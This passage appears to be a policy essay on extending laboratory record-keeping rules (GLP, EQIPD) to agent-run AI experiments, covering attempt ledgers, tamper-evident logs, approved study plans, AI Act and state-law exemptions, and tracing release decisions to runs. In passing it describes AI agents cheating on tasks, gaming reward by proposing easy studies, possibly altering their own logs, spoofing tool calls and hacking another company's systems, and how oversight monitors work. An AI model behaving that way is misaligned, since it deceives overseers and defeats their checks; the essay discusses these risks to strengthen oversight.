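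FDA's inspectors concentrate on the same things. According to FDA's 2016 analysis, they issued 101 GLP citations in fiscal year 2012, including 54 for organisation or personnel and 15 for study reports or records. The rest were for test materials and equipment, standard operating procedures, study conduct, protocols and animal care. None was for asking a question that the experiment could not answer. Covered laboratories also had lapses in record-keeping, and between 2007 and 2012 the share of inspections that found substantial noncompliance ranged from 2% to 12% a year.

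GLP does require some scientific controls where the danger is well known and easy to test for. Laboratories must check animal feed for contaminants that could interfere with a study. FDA gave the example of toxicity studies of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, in which the feed also contained varying amounts of the chemical. The control groups could not compensate for the erratic results, and the studies were worthless. But laboratories have no similar test for whether they have chosen the right mouse for a study.

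Statistical reliability depends partly on a study's design, and GLP does not set a sample size. The original positive effects with numerical results had a median sample size of 8. In an experiment that small, a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it. If scientists publish the significant results and drop the rest, the published effects will be too large, even if they recorded every measurement honestly. This would produce the kind of shrinkage the cancer project found, although there are other possible causes.

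GLP might do more to prevent selective reporting than its reputation for paperwork suggests. A laboratory that has fixed its analysis in an approved protocol cannot quietly switch to a more flattering one, and it has to keep the records of any covered study it abandons. But these protections apply only to covered studies. A scientist could run five exploratory experiments, see one work and open a covered study on that one alone, without putting the other four on the master schedule. Of the 158 effects the cancer project retested, the original papers had presented 86% as positive, and it is hard to believe that everything those laboratories tried succeeded that often.

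GLP would therefore have preserved some of the missing detail and exposed some of the selection, but it would not have fixed a badly designed experiment. Even with a complete log of the refusal experiment, someone would still have to notice that regrading only one of the three mixtures made the comparison unfair.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014) proposed a remedy that concerns study design more than records. In *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, they argued that scientists who study treatments in animals have two jobs. They have to pick a few promising treatments from a vast number of candidates and produce rigorous evidence about those few before anyone tries them on patients.

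On this account, exploratory research should build a sound theory of how a disease works. It can use many small experiments that change as the results come in, and its strength comes from agreement between different lines of evidence. Confirmatory research should show that a treatment has a strong, reproducible effect in a relevant animal model. It needs a hypothesis, sample size and analysis fixed in advance, as well as randomisation and blinding. Problems arise when scientists use an exploratory study to support a confirmatory claim. The three authors wanted research policy to discourage this, promote more confirmatory studies, and set separate guidelines for each kind of research.

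This boundary differs from GLP's, although both involve the word "exploratory". GLP depends on whether a regulator will rely on the result for safety, while Kimmelman and his co-authors were concerned with how strong a conclusion the study can support. The last animal test of whether a drug works before a human trial is usually exempt from GLP, but they would want it to be confirmatory. A two-year toxicity study is covered by GLP, though part of its purpose is to check many organs for any sign of harm, which is closer to exploration.

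The cancer project's experience supports leaving exploratory work flexible. Writing a protocol and getting it through peer review took an average of 49 weeks, before anyone had prepared the laboratory. Errington and colleagues report that 51 of the 76 experiments the team then started needed changes to the protocol, and that the team could make those changes in full for only 21. In one case, the mice did not develop the tumours that the rest of the experiment required. These experiments repeated published work and followed plans that experts had approved. Scientists trying something for the first time would have to change their plans more often, and under GLP they would need a written reason and a signature each time.

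A low replication rate may not mean that exploratory research is too loose. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical testing. They accept that many of the findings it currently selects are not reproducible, but point out that nobody knows how accurate its rejections are, and some of the rejected ideas may be real.

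Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate treatments work, and that exploratory studies pick out 8 of those 10 but also pass 9 of the 90 that don't work. Only 8 of the 17 leads, or 47%, are real. Stricter studies might pass only 2 ineffective treatments but find only 5 effective ones. About 70% of the leads would then be real, but the studies would miss 5 effective treatments instead of 2. Which system is better depends on what it costs to follow up an ineffective treatment and what patients lose when an effective one is missed.

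This defence works only if someone does the follow-up before relying on the lead. It also doesn't excuse the missing methods and data, which make the follow-up slower and more expensive without helping anyone discover anything. The label "exploratory" also needs to be backed by a dated record of what the study was meant to be, as "range-finding" does under GLP.

### Voluntary standards for exempt research

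Two voluntary systems are meant to improve exempt research without bringing it under GLP. The older one comes from TDR, a tropical disease research programme hosted by the World Health Organization. Its handbook, *Quality Practices in Basic Biomedical Research* (2006), is for laboratories that do unregulated discovery work. Like GLP, it calls for trained staff, maintained equipment, a written study plan, standard procedures for routine tasks, prompt and traceable records, and an archive. TDR promoted it largely through training. The handbook makes most sense as a way to prevent missing records, and a laboratory could follow it carefully and still run experiments that were too small.

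EQIPD (European Quality in Preclinical Data) goes further into design. A consortium of universities and drug companies developed it with money from the European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative. *Introduction to the EQIPD quality system* (Bespalov and colleagues, 2021) sets out its 18 core requirements and defines quality as the fitness of data for their intended use. This is close to FDA's test of purpose, but under EQIPD the scientists and the users of their data decide what the purpose demands. The system does not prescribe how to meet a requirement, and outside assessment is optional.

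Three of the requirements would suit agent-run research with little change. An investigator must declare in advance whether a study is meant to inform a formal knowledge claim. Reported results must be traceable to the data behind them, which requires something like a provenance record. A report must also disclose every repetition of a study, experiment or test, whatever the outcome. This attempt accounting covers the four unsuccessful experiments that GLP's master schedule would miss.

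There is little direct evidence that either system makes findings more reliable. The most relevant experiment from the EQIPD consortium tested only one component, a shared protocol. *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo et al., 2022) reports that seven laboratories gave mice drugs and measured how far the animals travelled. When the laboratories switched from their own protocols to a common one, their results varied much less from site to site. But they had all found consistent drug effects even with their own protocols, because the team had chosen drugs known to change how much mice move. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a common protocol would help with effects as fragile as those in the cancer papers.

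## Which duties to limit: logs, prior plans and sign-off

EQIPD asks laboratories for only some of what GLP requires. GLP applies all of its duties to covered studies and none to exempt ones. This made sense in 1978, when people wrote most observations by hand and every duty took staff time. When agents run the research, software can perform several of these duties during the experiment. A company could apply those to every run and reserve the duties that take more staff time for a few.

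| Duty | What it costs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic capture | Machine time, under 1% of the run in one measurement | A wrong code version, dataset or setting |
| Attempt accounting | One short entry per run | A result picked from many tries, or crashes left out of an average |
| Protection against alteration | A signature and timestamp per record | Edited, deleted or backdated entries |
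| Retention | Storage, small for a log entry and large for a trained model | Nothing at the time, but later checks depend on it |
| Plan approved in advance | A person's time, once per study | Missing runs, changed measures, claims that grew |
| Human review | Minutes to hours of a person's time | An unfair comparison or a badly chosen test |
| Sign-off | Seconds to sign, plus the review that makes the signature worth having | Nothing directly, but it names who must answer for an error |

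Capture, accounting, protection and retention mostly use machine time. Plans, review and sign-off use people's time, which does not get cheaper as agents get faster. Timing also matters, because some duties cannot be performed late. A person can review a run a year later if the records exist, but nobody can recover a random seed that the software never saved, or approve a plan in advance once the experiment has finished.

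### Capturing each run

With automatic capture, software makes the record while a job runs. Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, measured how much this slows training. They trained models to recognise geological structures in seismic images, and their software recorded an event at the start and end of every batch of training data. One run produced about 15,000 events. With eight runs at once on 48 graphics processors, the fastest setting, which sent events in groups of 50, added 8.6 seconds to 21.3 minutes of training, or 0.67%. Sending events one at a time was about 7% slower.

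The hardware is now old, and the runs were ordinary training scripts, with no agent making choices. An agent's run also depends on its prompts and the rest of its context, which Ding and colleagues call "the unlogged variable". Software for capturing this part is less mature. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's session without changing the agent. In ten test scenarios, it caught every expected call to a model and every call to a tool made through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But the records were only about 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because the system does not yet capture some types of event.

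Even partial capture would have been enough to expose the grading error in the refusal experiment. If the software had stored the grader's version beside each score, the log would have recorded that the repaired grader scored one mixture and the faulty grader scored the other two. A short script could have found that mismatch without anyone reading the log.

### Counting every attempt

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) reports the largest published test of attempt accounting for agents. In May 2026, Wong ran 1,445 trials on six machine-learning tasks, ranging from training a simple classifier on synthetic data to training a small language model. A language model proposed one change at a time, such as a new learning rate, and a worker program applied the change and ran the training.

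A separate program, the control plane, did everything else. It checked that the change touched only permitted files, read the score, kept the change if the score beat the best so far, and added one entry to a ledger whatever the outcome. It also wrote a marker file before each trial and deleted it when the trial ended. If a job crashed, the marker remained, and no new trial could start until the ledger had an entry for the crash.

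Of the 1,445 trials, 662 ran without improving the score, and 547 failed because of crashes, invalid settings or proposals that the worker could not apply. The control plane kept the changes from the other 236. A record of only the kept changes would have omitted 84% of the trials.

Wong also ran two comparison campaigns with failure entries turned off, while an independent log counted every trial. All 30 trials on the language-model task failed, so that ledger was empty. The other campaign, on bank-marketing data, ran 20 trials and left 7 entries. In total, 43 of the 50 trials went unrecorded, whereas the full system recorded all 50 in matched campaigns.

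The loss of 43 trials is a less significant finding than it seems, because Wong set the looser ledger to skip failed trials. The number also depends on the two tasks, which Wong picked to span a range of failure rates. A different pair might have lost five trials. The claim that all 1,445 trials had complete provenance needs the same caution. The system generates a trial's five identifiers from the trial's own ID, so a trial that failed before producing any change to the code still has an identifier for the change.

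None of the 43 lost trials had a valid score, so the agent could not have picked one of them as its winner. Losing them can still bias a comparison between two versions of a model if one crashes more often and the agent averages only the runs that finished. The 662 discarded trials matter more for judging a headline result, because the agent could have picked any of them as its winner.

### The best of twenty

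Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training script and none of them makes any difference. The scores will still vary with the random seeds, and one of them will be the highest. Assume that the noise is normal and independent from run to run, and measure each score x in standard deviations from the mean that all 20 runs share. The chance that every score falls below x is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected value of the highest score is therefore

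∫ x · 20 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87.

If all 20 versions would score 70% on average and the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the agent can expect its best score to be nearly 72%. Rerunning that version with a new seed would give 70% on average. The best score is expected to exceed the average by 1.16 standard deviations with 5 versions and by 2.51 with 100.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the runs usually share a test set and most of their code. If every pair of runs had a correlation of 0.5, the expected lead of the best of 20 would fall to about 1.32 standard deviations, which is still large enough to be mistaken for progress.

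One of Wong's own campaigns illustrates the danger. In 20 trials, the agent raised a classifier's score from 0.7747 to 0.7827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Wong trained the baseline with five different seeds, its scores ranged from 0.771 to 0.811 and averaged 0.785, slightly above the agent's best result. Wong therefore does not claim an improvement.

Readers have no reason to discount the best result or ask for a fresh run unless they know it was picked from, say, 20 trials. Attempt accounting is therefore unusually useful for the effort it takes, since the count of trials is a single number that the software already has.

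### Keeping the record intact

A ledger of attempts is useful only if nobody can alter it afterwards. Wong's ledger revealed a flaw in 15 of the campaigns, which compared ways of giving the agent a memory of earlier trials. Each was supposed to start from the same training script. Every ledger entry included a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, of the files the agent could edit. The hashes showed that the campaigns had started from different versions of the script, which made the comparison unfair, so Wong discarded the results and ran all 15 again.

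The rerun scripts deleted the old ledgers, and the new campaigns reused the old names. The control plane never overwrites an entry, but a script outside it could delete the whole file. Wong disclosed this; otherwise, the surviving ledgers would have looked complete. GLP addresses this problem with the master schedule. The equivalent for automated research would be a second log of every campaign that starts, kept under someone else's control.

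Commercial tools offer little protection of this kind. In June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools that trace what agents do and found none that could prove its stored records unaltered. NovaFabric adds a digital signature, a timestamp from a trusted service and an entry in an append-only log. The log's fingerprint is computed from all its entries, so anyone who kept an old fingerprint can detect later changes to the entries it covers. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering used in the tests. A trusted timestamp would also make backdating of the kind alleged in the IBT case much harder.

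### What an approved plan adds

Complete logs don't show what should have happened. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose that a person approve a "study contract" before an agent starts work. The contract fixes the question, the data, the versions to compare, the measures, the list of expected runs, the evidence required and how broad the conclusion may be. Software then compares the contract with what the agent did.

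To explore what reviewers miss without such a plan, Waks and Glocker wrote eight small study packages and a copy of each with one fault added. Eighteen AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reviewed all 16 packages, one at a time and without the approved contract. They could judge a package defective or clean, or answer that they could not decide.

| Fault planted in the package | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
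|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
| Compared versions had unequal seeds, training budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim extends beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Manifest for reconstructing the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Executed workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| Output file does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
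| A required file of results is missing | 1 |

The models caught contradictions visible inside the package. They almost never flagged something that was missing, because they had no document showing that it should be there. Whenever a model failed to flag a fault, it abstained or failed to return a usable answer rather than passing the package as clean.

The test was small and partly biased towards this result. All the judgments concern the same eight invented pairs, and the reviewers were models, so the scores are weak evidence of how human reviewers would do. The prompt included a warning that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and an instruction to abstain when unsure, though it also listed both of the faults the models kept missing as examples of what to look for. Some packages still contained traces of the approval, including the mismatched fingerprints that all 18 models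 noticed.

A simple rule-based checker that had the contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. But Waks and Glocker had also given it a rule written for each fault, so we cannot credit its success to the contract alone. They say a fair comparison, with the same information for everyone, still needs to be done.

Their argument for plans doesn't depend on the experiment. Two studies could produce identical packages that both lack a certain test result. If the first study's plan required that test and the second's made it optional, only the first study is deficient. But a reviewer who sees only the packages must treat the two studies alike, however skilled or careful the reviewer is.

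The most useful part of the contract for agent-run research may be the list of expected runs. If a plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final account has to explain all 24, and repeating a failed run does not add to the total. The refusal experiment was designed to have 45 training and evaluation runs, plus presumably one analysis. Checking the 59 actual runs against that list would have shown 13 extras: two restarted training runs, ten repeated evaluations and a second analysis. The researcher would then have had reason to ask about each extra run before she forwarded the page.

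Agents revise their plans constantly, so a plan that fixed every step would be useless. Waks and Glocker would instead approve the rules for making changes, including what the agent may search over and when it may stop. Their example is batch size, which looks like an engineering detail but can alter the result, so the contract has to specify whether the agent may change it. The agent in the refusal experiment changed the batch size after a crash, and nobody had decided whether that was allowed. So far Waks and Glocker have implemented only part of this scheme.

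Planning takes less time per run than it seems to, because one plan covers a whole study. If the researcher had spent half an hour approving the design of the refusal experiment, that would have been about 30 seconds for each of the 59 runs. Half an hour is still too long to spend on every passing idea, but an agent could write a short plan before each study and the software could timestamp it, which would take almost no human time. If no one reviews the plan, though, the agent might leave the measure or the data split vague and settle it after seeing the scores. Human approval mainly guards against that vagueness, so a company could require it only for studies whose results it will rely on.

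### How much people can review

Roughly 30,000 agents are at work at once inside Anthropic. If each finished one run every four hours, they would finish 180,000 runs a day. If a person could review a run in five minutes, reviewing them all would take 15,000 hours a day, or 1,875 people working eight hours each. Reviewing 1% would take 150 hours, or about 19 people. The four hours and the five minutes are assumptions, chosen only to give a sense of scale.

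These figures may well be too high, since not every agent runs experiments. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the agents as doing both research and engineering. Even if only one in ten ran experiments, full review would occupy nearly 190 people. But five minutes is optimistic. In that time a reviewer could read the summary of the refusal experiment, but probably couldn't discover that the agent had repaired the grader.

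Anthropic already uses software to decide which agent transcripts its staff read. Mint reports that one monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. According to Business Today, the flagged transcripts are one or two in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. Because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, they would probably not flag an agent that regraded one mixture out of three.

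Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, suggests a similar division of labour for scientific publishing. Software would check whether the code runs as described, the numbers agree and the citations are real, while people would judge whether the result and its framing are sound. Some conferences have tried rerunning their authors' code, and Lovén concludes from their experience that the shortage is of evaluators, not technology.

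If people can review only 1% of runs, a random sample would give each faulty run a 1% chance of being reviewed, even if a company was about to base a major decision on it. Reviewers would use the same 150 hours better by choosing runs according to what depends on them, as GLP does.

Sign-off should be required no more often than review. A manager who had to sign for 1,800 runs a day would soon sign without looking, and such a signature is worse than none because other people rely on it. Lovén cites a check of one journal issue whose articles carried badges for open data, where only one article in 14 fully reproduced. Waks and Glocker add that the approval has to come from an authenticated person through a channel the agent does not control, so a message in a chat window would not count.

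Copying the whole GLP exemption would relieve an AI company of some duties it should keep. Exempting a run from capture and attempt accounting would save less than 1% of its computing time, if Souza and colleagues' result carries over, and would lose information that nobody could recover. Exempting it from approval, review and sign-off would save nearly all the human effort. The refusal experiment became evidence only after it had ended, when it was too late to start recording it. It therefore seems better to log every run but require sign-off on very few.

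### Objections to recording everything

Storing the records should be feasible. If each of Souza and colleagues' 15,000 events took up one kilobyte, a run would need 15 megabytes, and 180,000 runs a day would fill about a petabyte a year. A company that trains frontier models can store that much. Sealing the records should also be feasible. If each run needs one request, 180,000 runs a day would require about two requests a second, and NovaFabric accepted at most about 62 a second in a test with 314 machines.

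Copies of every trained model would take up much more storage than short log entries. A company could keep the short entries for all runs and the large files only for runs subject to the full rules, but failures in the other runs would then be harder to investigate. Wong published the ledgers but not the code changes and raw logs they refer to, so a reader can check the number of failures but can't investigate any of them.

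Confidentiality is a harder problem because logs pick up passwords and personal data along with everything else. NovaFabric can remove passwords and similar credentials and certify their removal. After repairs, it found all 14 types of credential planted in a test and left 9 harmless decoys alone. Commercial secrets are harder to remove because a reviewer may need to see them. Anthropic cited commercial secrecy for its redactions to METR's study, ETV Bharat reported. A company can keep a complete log without publishing it, but a full list of failed ideas would be worth stealing, and a court might order the company to hand it over. Lawsuits exposed Monsanto's dealings with IBT that way. The chance of such exposure is a good reason to keep records, though it is probably also why some companies would prefer not to keep them.

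People wouldn't read most of the logs, but a record can be valuable long after it is made, as IBT's raw data were. Software can also check every entry for simple faults, such as a missing run or a comparison that used two versions of the grader. Wong hasn't tested whether a ledger helps people find mistakes, but proposes an experiment that would plant errors and time the reviewers.

The most serious objection is that an agent can shape its own record. Wong's ledger stores the agent's explanation for each change, and that explanation may be wrong or self-serving. Waks and Glocker therefore treat everything an agent writes about its work as untrusted, and assume that the observations reach the log by a path the agent cannot alter. This assumption could fail. Ghaffary mentions that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.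 An agent capable of that might also reach a log on the network of the company that runs it. Signatures help only if the agent cannot get the signing key, because whoever holds the key can sign a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that no later check in NovaFabric would detect such a record.

An agent can make a record misleading without breaking into anything. If the company rewards it for keeping to approved plans, it may learn to propose narrow studies that are easy to complete, a risk that Waks and Glocker raise themselves. It could also try 20 settings in a single script, which a ledger that counts jobs would show as one attempt. The company could detect the extra attempts by running the grader on a separate system and counting every request for a score.

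## Drawing the line at deployment decisions

A company that logs every run but has people plan, review and sign for only a few needs a rule for choosing which ones. FDA chooses the studies that support an application. AI companies rarely have to file an application before releasing a model, but someone still decides to release it, usually after reading a written summary of the tests. The closest equivalent to FDA's rule would require people to plan, review and sign for the runs on which that summary is based.

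A deployment decision puts a model into use, inside or outside the company that developed it. Several laws already place lighter requirements on work done before that point than on the evidence that supports the decision, but they define that point differently.

### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts research mainly according to when it takes place. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development on an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, according to the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes much the same exemption for businesses in plainer words, and includes prototyping in the exempt work.

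Article 2(6) depends on purpose instead. It exempts any system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with its output. The aim was to support innovation and respect freedom of science, according to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*. The word "sole" probably excludes most of the agents that AI companies use, because the companies sell the same models to programmers and office workers. Under the same recital, any other AI system stays subject to the Act even when people use it for research. The Act can therefore apply to an agent even if the experiment it ran is exempt.

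Laboratories have found these exemptions hard to apply. When the European Commission described the guidance it planned for 2026, it mentioned requests for more detail about them, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical product development. Much of that work is near the line between studies that must follow GLP and those that need not.

The Act is also unclear about a model that only the company's own staff use. It defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use to a customer "or for own use in the Union". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that this wording can cover systems a company builds for itself, unless it built them purely for scientific research. He treats the question as open because the Act never mentions internal deployment. On his reading, the research exemption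 would end when staff start using the system, which can be long before customers do. He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

His reading is easier to defend for AI systems than for models. The phrase about own use applies only to AI systems, such as a coding tool built around a model. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

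Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers testing and evaluation results, the training process, and the reasons for the main design choices. The provider made those choices during the exempt period, so it can document them properly only if it kept records before the Act required any.

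Companies may also sign a Code of Practice for the most capable models to show that they comply. Signatories provide a Model Report, which Pistillo points out must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models. If an agent wrote the grader for its successor's safety tests, the report is a natural place to disclose that.

### California, New York and a duty that disappeared

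California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer deploys such a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

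Internal use is not deployment under this definition, but SB 53 still regulates it. A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", though the law does not define "extensively". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require the developer to keep the runs behind these summaries. If the developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

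New York nearly went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in any mandatory assessment of a model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records until five years after the model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

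The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the duty to keep replicable test records. It repeals the whole earlier article, replaces it with one close to SB 53, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE, 2025 text | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own use of a model | Not deployment, but needs regular risk summaries | Deployment, except for developing or evaluating models or complying with the law | Not deployment, but needs regular risk summaries |
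| Test records | Published summaries only | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure | Published summaries only |
| What the developer must keep | Redacted information, five years | Test records and safety protocol, deployment plus five years | Redacted information, five years |

The lost duty was the closest of these rules to GLP, because it applied to tests that a company used in a specified assessment. But it left a gap that GLP's master schedule was meant to close. A developer that ran an evaluation six times and used one result in its assessment would have had to record only that run. An outsider could have repeated the procedure without learning about the other five.

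The remaining provisions give developers an indirect reason to keep records. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer with complete logs can more easily show that its statement was reasonable. New York's new oversight office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, though the amended act doesn't specify whether the office could use them to restore the old record-keeping duty.

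New York exempts its accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no similar exemption, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). FDA refused to exempt universities because they do contract testing, and an AI company could likewise pay a university to test a model.

FDA's 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs excludes drug discovery, much as GLP excludes the search for a useful compound. For the uses it covers, the guidance grades risk instead of sorting models into covered and exempt. The grade depends on model influence (how much the answer depends on the AI model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). The same two factors would help an AI company decide how closely to examine a run once it knows that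 the run matters.

### Tracing a decision to its runs

None of these laws specifies how to find the runs behind a decision. A company could work backwards from the document the decision-maker relies on, which might be an internal memo or a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model).

1. List the claims. Someone goes through the document and writes down each factual statement that would matter to the decision if it were wrong.
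2. Trace each claim to its runs. The provenance records should lead from a number in the document to the jobs that produced it, with the exact model version that each job tested.
3. Add the scoring code and tools. This includes the grader, the test set, any model that acted as a judge and the runs that checked whether these worked. GLP covers support laboratories for the same reason.
4. Add every other attempt at the same question. The attempt log supplies these.

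The last step requires defining "the same question", because otherwise an agent could make each attempt look like a separate inquiry by changing the prompt slightly. A workable test is to count a run as an attempt if the company would have cited it for this claim had the result been better.

Software can do some of the tracing. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a signed statement that links the logs of an agent's sessions to the outcome those sessions affected. The main example of an outcome is a commit, which is a saved change to a body of code. The statement contains a fingerprint of the commit and can also contain a fingerprint of each session log. It must name an accountable owner and may name a human reviewer. A company could attach the same kind of statement to a decision document and refuse to release a model if the statement was missing or failed verification.

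A commit has no identifier until someone makes it, and agents may have started work long before that, so Kainan and Hershman's format also allows an earlier label, such as the name of the feature under development, to connect the sessions. A release decision has the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent may run an evaluation weeks before anyone opens the document that will cite it. Fixing a label for the question when the work starts would make the trace much easier.

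The two work for JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and releasing code, and their paper describes the design without reporting results from its use. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows which signer produced the statement, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. For a commit, they count the sessions that edited the committed code, so a session whose work the agent discarded would be left out. That is adequate for tracing where a line of code came from, but not for judging a test result, where the discarded attempts matter most.

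The trace should also rely on the computing platform's own logs, because transcripts can contain spoofed tool calls. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review of the Hugging Face attack found such calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model, and the decision document contains 30 claims that matter. Eight concern things such as contracts and staffing, and 22 depend on runs.

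| Step | Runs added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced the cited results | 64 | 64 |
| Runs that built or checked the graders and tools | 90 | 154 |
| Other attempts at the same questions | 210 | 364 |

One claim in the document is that the model complies with 2.0% of harmful requests, below the company's limit of 3%. The number is correct and comes from a single evaluation in which the grader marked 20 of 1,000 answers as harmful.

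Other runs checked the grader. In one of them, people had labelled 50 answers in a sample as harmful, and the grader caught 40 of them. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful answers in general and never flags a harmless one, the true rate of harmful answers in the cited evaluation was about 2.0% ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%, which is still below the limit.

The attempt log then shows that agents had evaluated this version of the model eight times, with small differences in the prompts. Two of the jobs crashed, and the other six gave rates of 2.0%, 2.7%, 3.1%, 3.4%, 3.7% and 4.3%, an average of 3.2%. Much of the spread could be chance, since 1,000 requests give a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is a good reason to use the average instead of the lowest result. Correcting for the grader raises the average to 4.0%. The document reported half that rate, which made the model appear to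 pass comfortably when it had failed the limit.

The work is manageable. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 64 cited runs, ten minutes on each of the 90 supporting runs and two minutes on each of the 210 other attempts, the total is 54 hours, or about seven working days. If the company made 400,000 runs in the three months before the decision, the reviewer would look at fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

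FDA's two factors suggest how to divide the 54 hours. The claim about harmful requests deserves the most attention because it depends on one kind of test and an error could hurt people. A claim that the model handles 14 languages could depend just as much on a single test, but an error would mostly annoy customers. An error would be most serious in a claim that the model gives no expert help with biological weapons, but if outside specialists have also tested the model, that claim depends less on any one of the company's own runs.

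However, the procedure rewards vagueness, since a document containing only the sentence "we judge the model safe to release" would have almost nothing to trace. Companies could prevent this by deciding in advance which questions the document must answer, and SB 53 already makes large developers publish how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could go further and require companies to answer a list of questions and identify the runs behind each answer. Someone also has to ask the people who made the decision what else persuaded them, because a chart that an agent produced for a meeting can settle an argument without ever appearing in the document. The runs behind such a chart belong in the trace.

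### Why scoring choices need records

METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these estimates robust. The largest is more than 23 times the smallest, a bigger difference than that between many successive generations of models.

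An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 30 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the cheating attempts are left out. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by honest means. A company worried about dangerous abilities may prefer one of the higher figures, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly.

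The choice of estimate can determine the deployment decision. If a company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's estimates but not under the third. If a document gave only one number, its readers would not know there had been a choice.

The records that would help are short. The company would have to log the scoring rule and when it was adopted, particularly whether that was before or after anyone saw the scores. It would also have to log which attempts the evaluator classed as cheating and who or what classed them. A sceptical reviewer could then use those labels and the stored transcripts to recalculate the result under another rule without running the model again. The final 40% alone isn't enough to work out that the result might have been 70% under a different rule.

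Models increasingly help with this part of the work too. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations and analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. OpenAI said the same month that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose test results and evaluations.

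These disclosures make it hard to defend an exemption for scoring code, even though they don't show that either model distorted anything and debugging is a sensible use of a model that programs well. If the model under test has edited the grader, the edit is part of the evidence about the model. A reviewer needs to see what the model edited, whether the scores changed afterwards and whether someone independent of the model approved the edit.

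### How far behind the model to trace

The procedure has worked so far because it stopped at the model. But a reviewer who applied it literally could continue past that point, because nearly all of an AI company's research feeds into its next model. The released version behaves as it does because of its training data, and someone chose that data because of experiments like the one on refusals.

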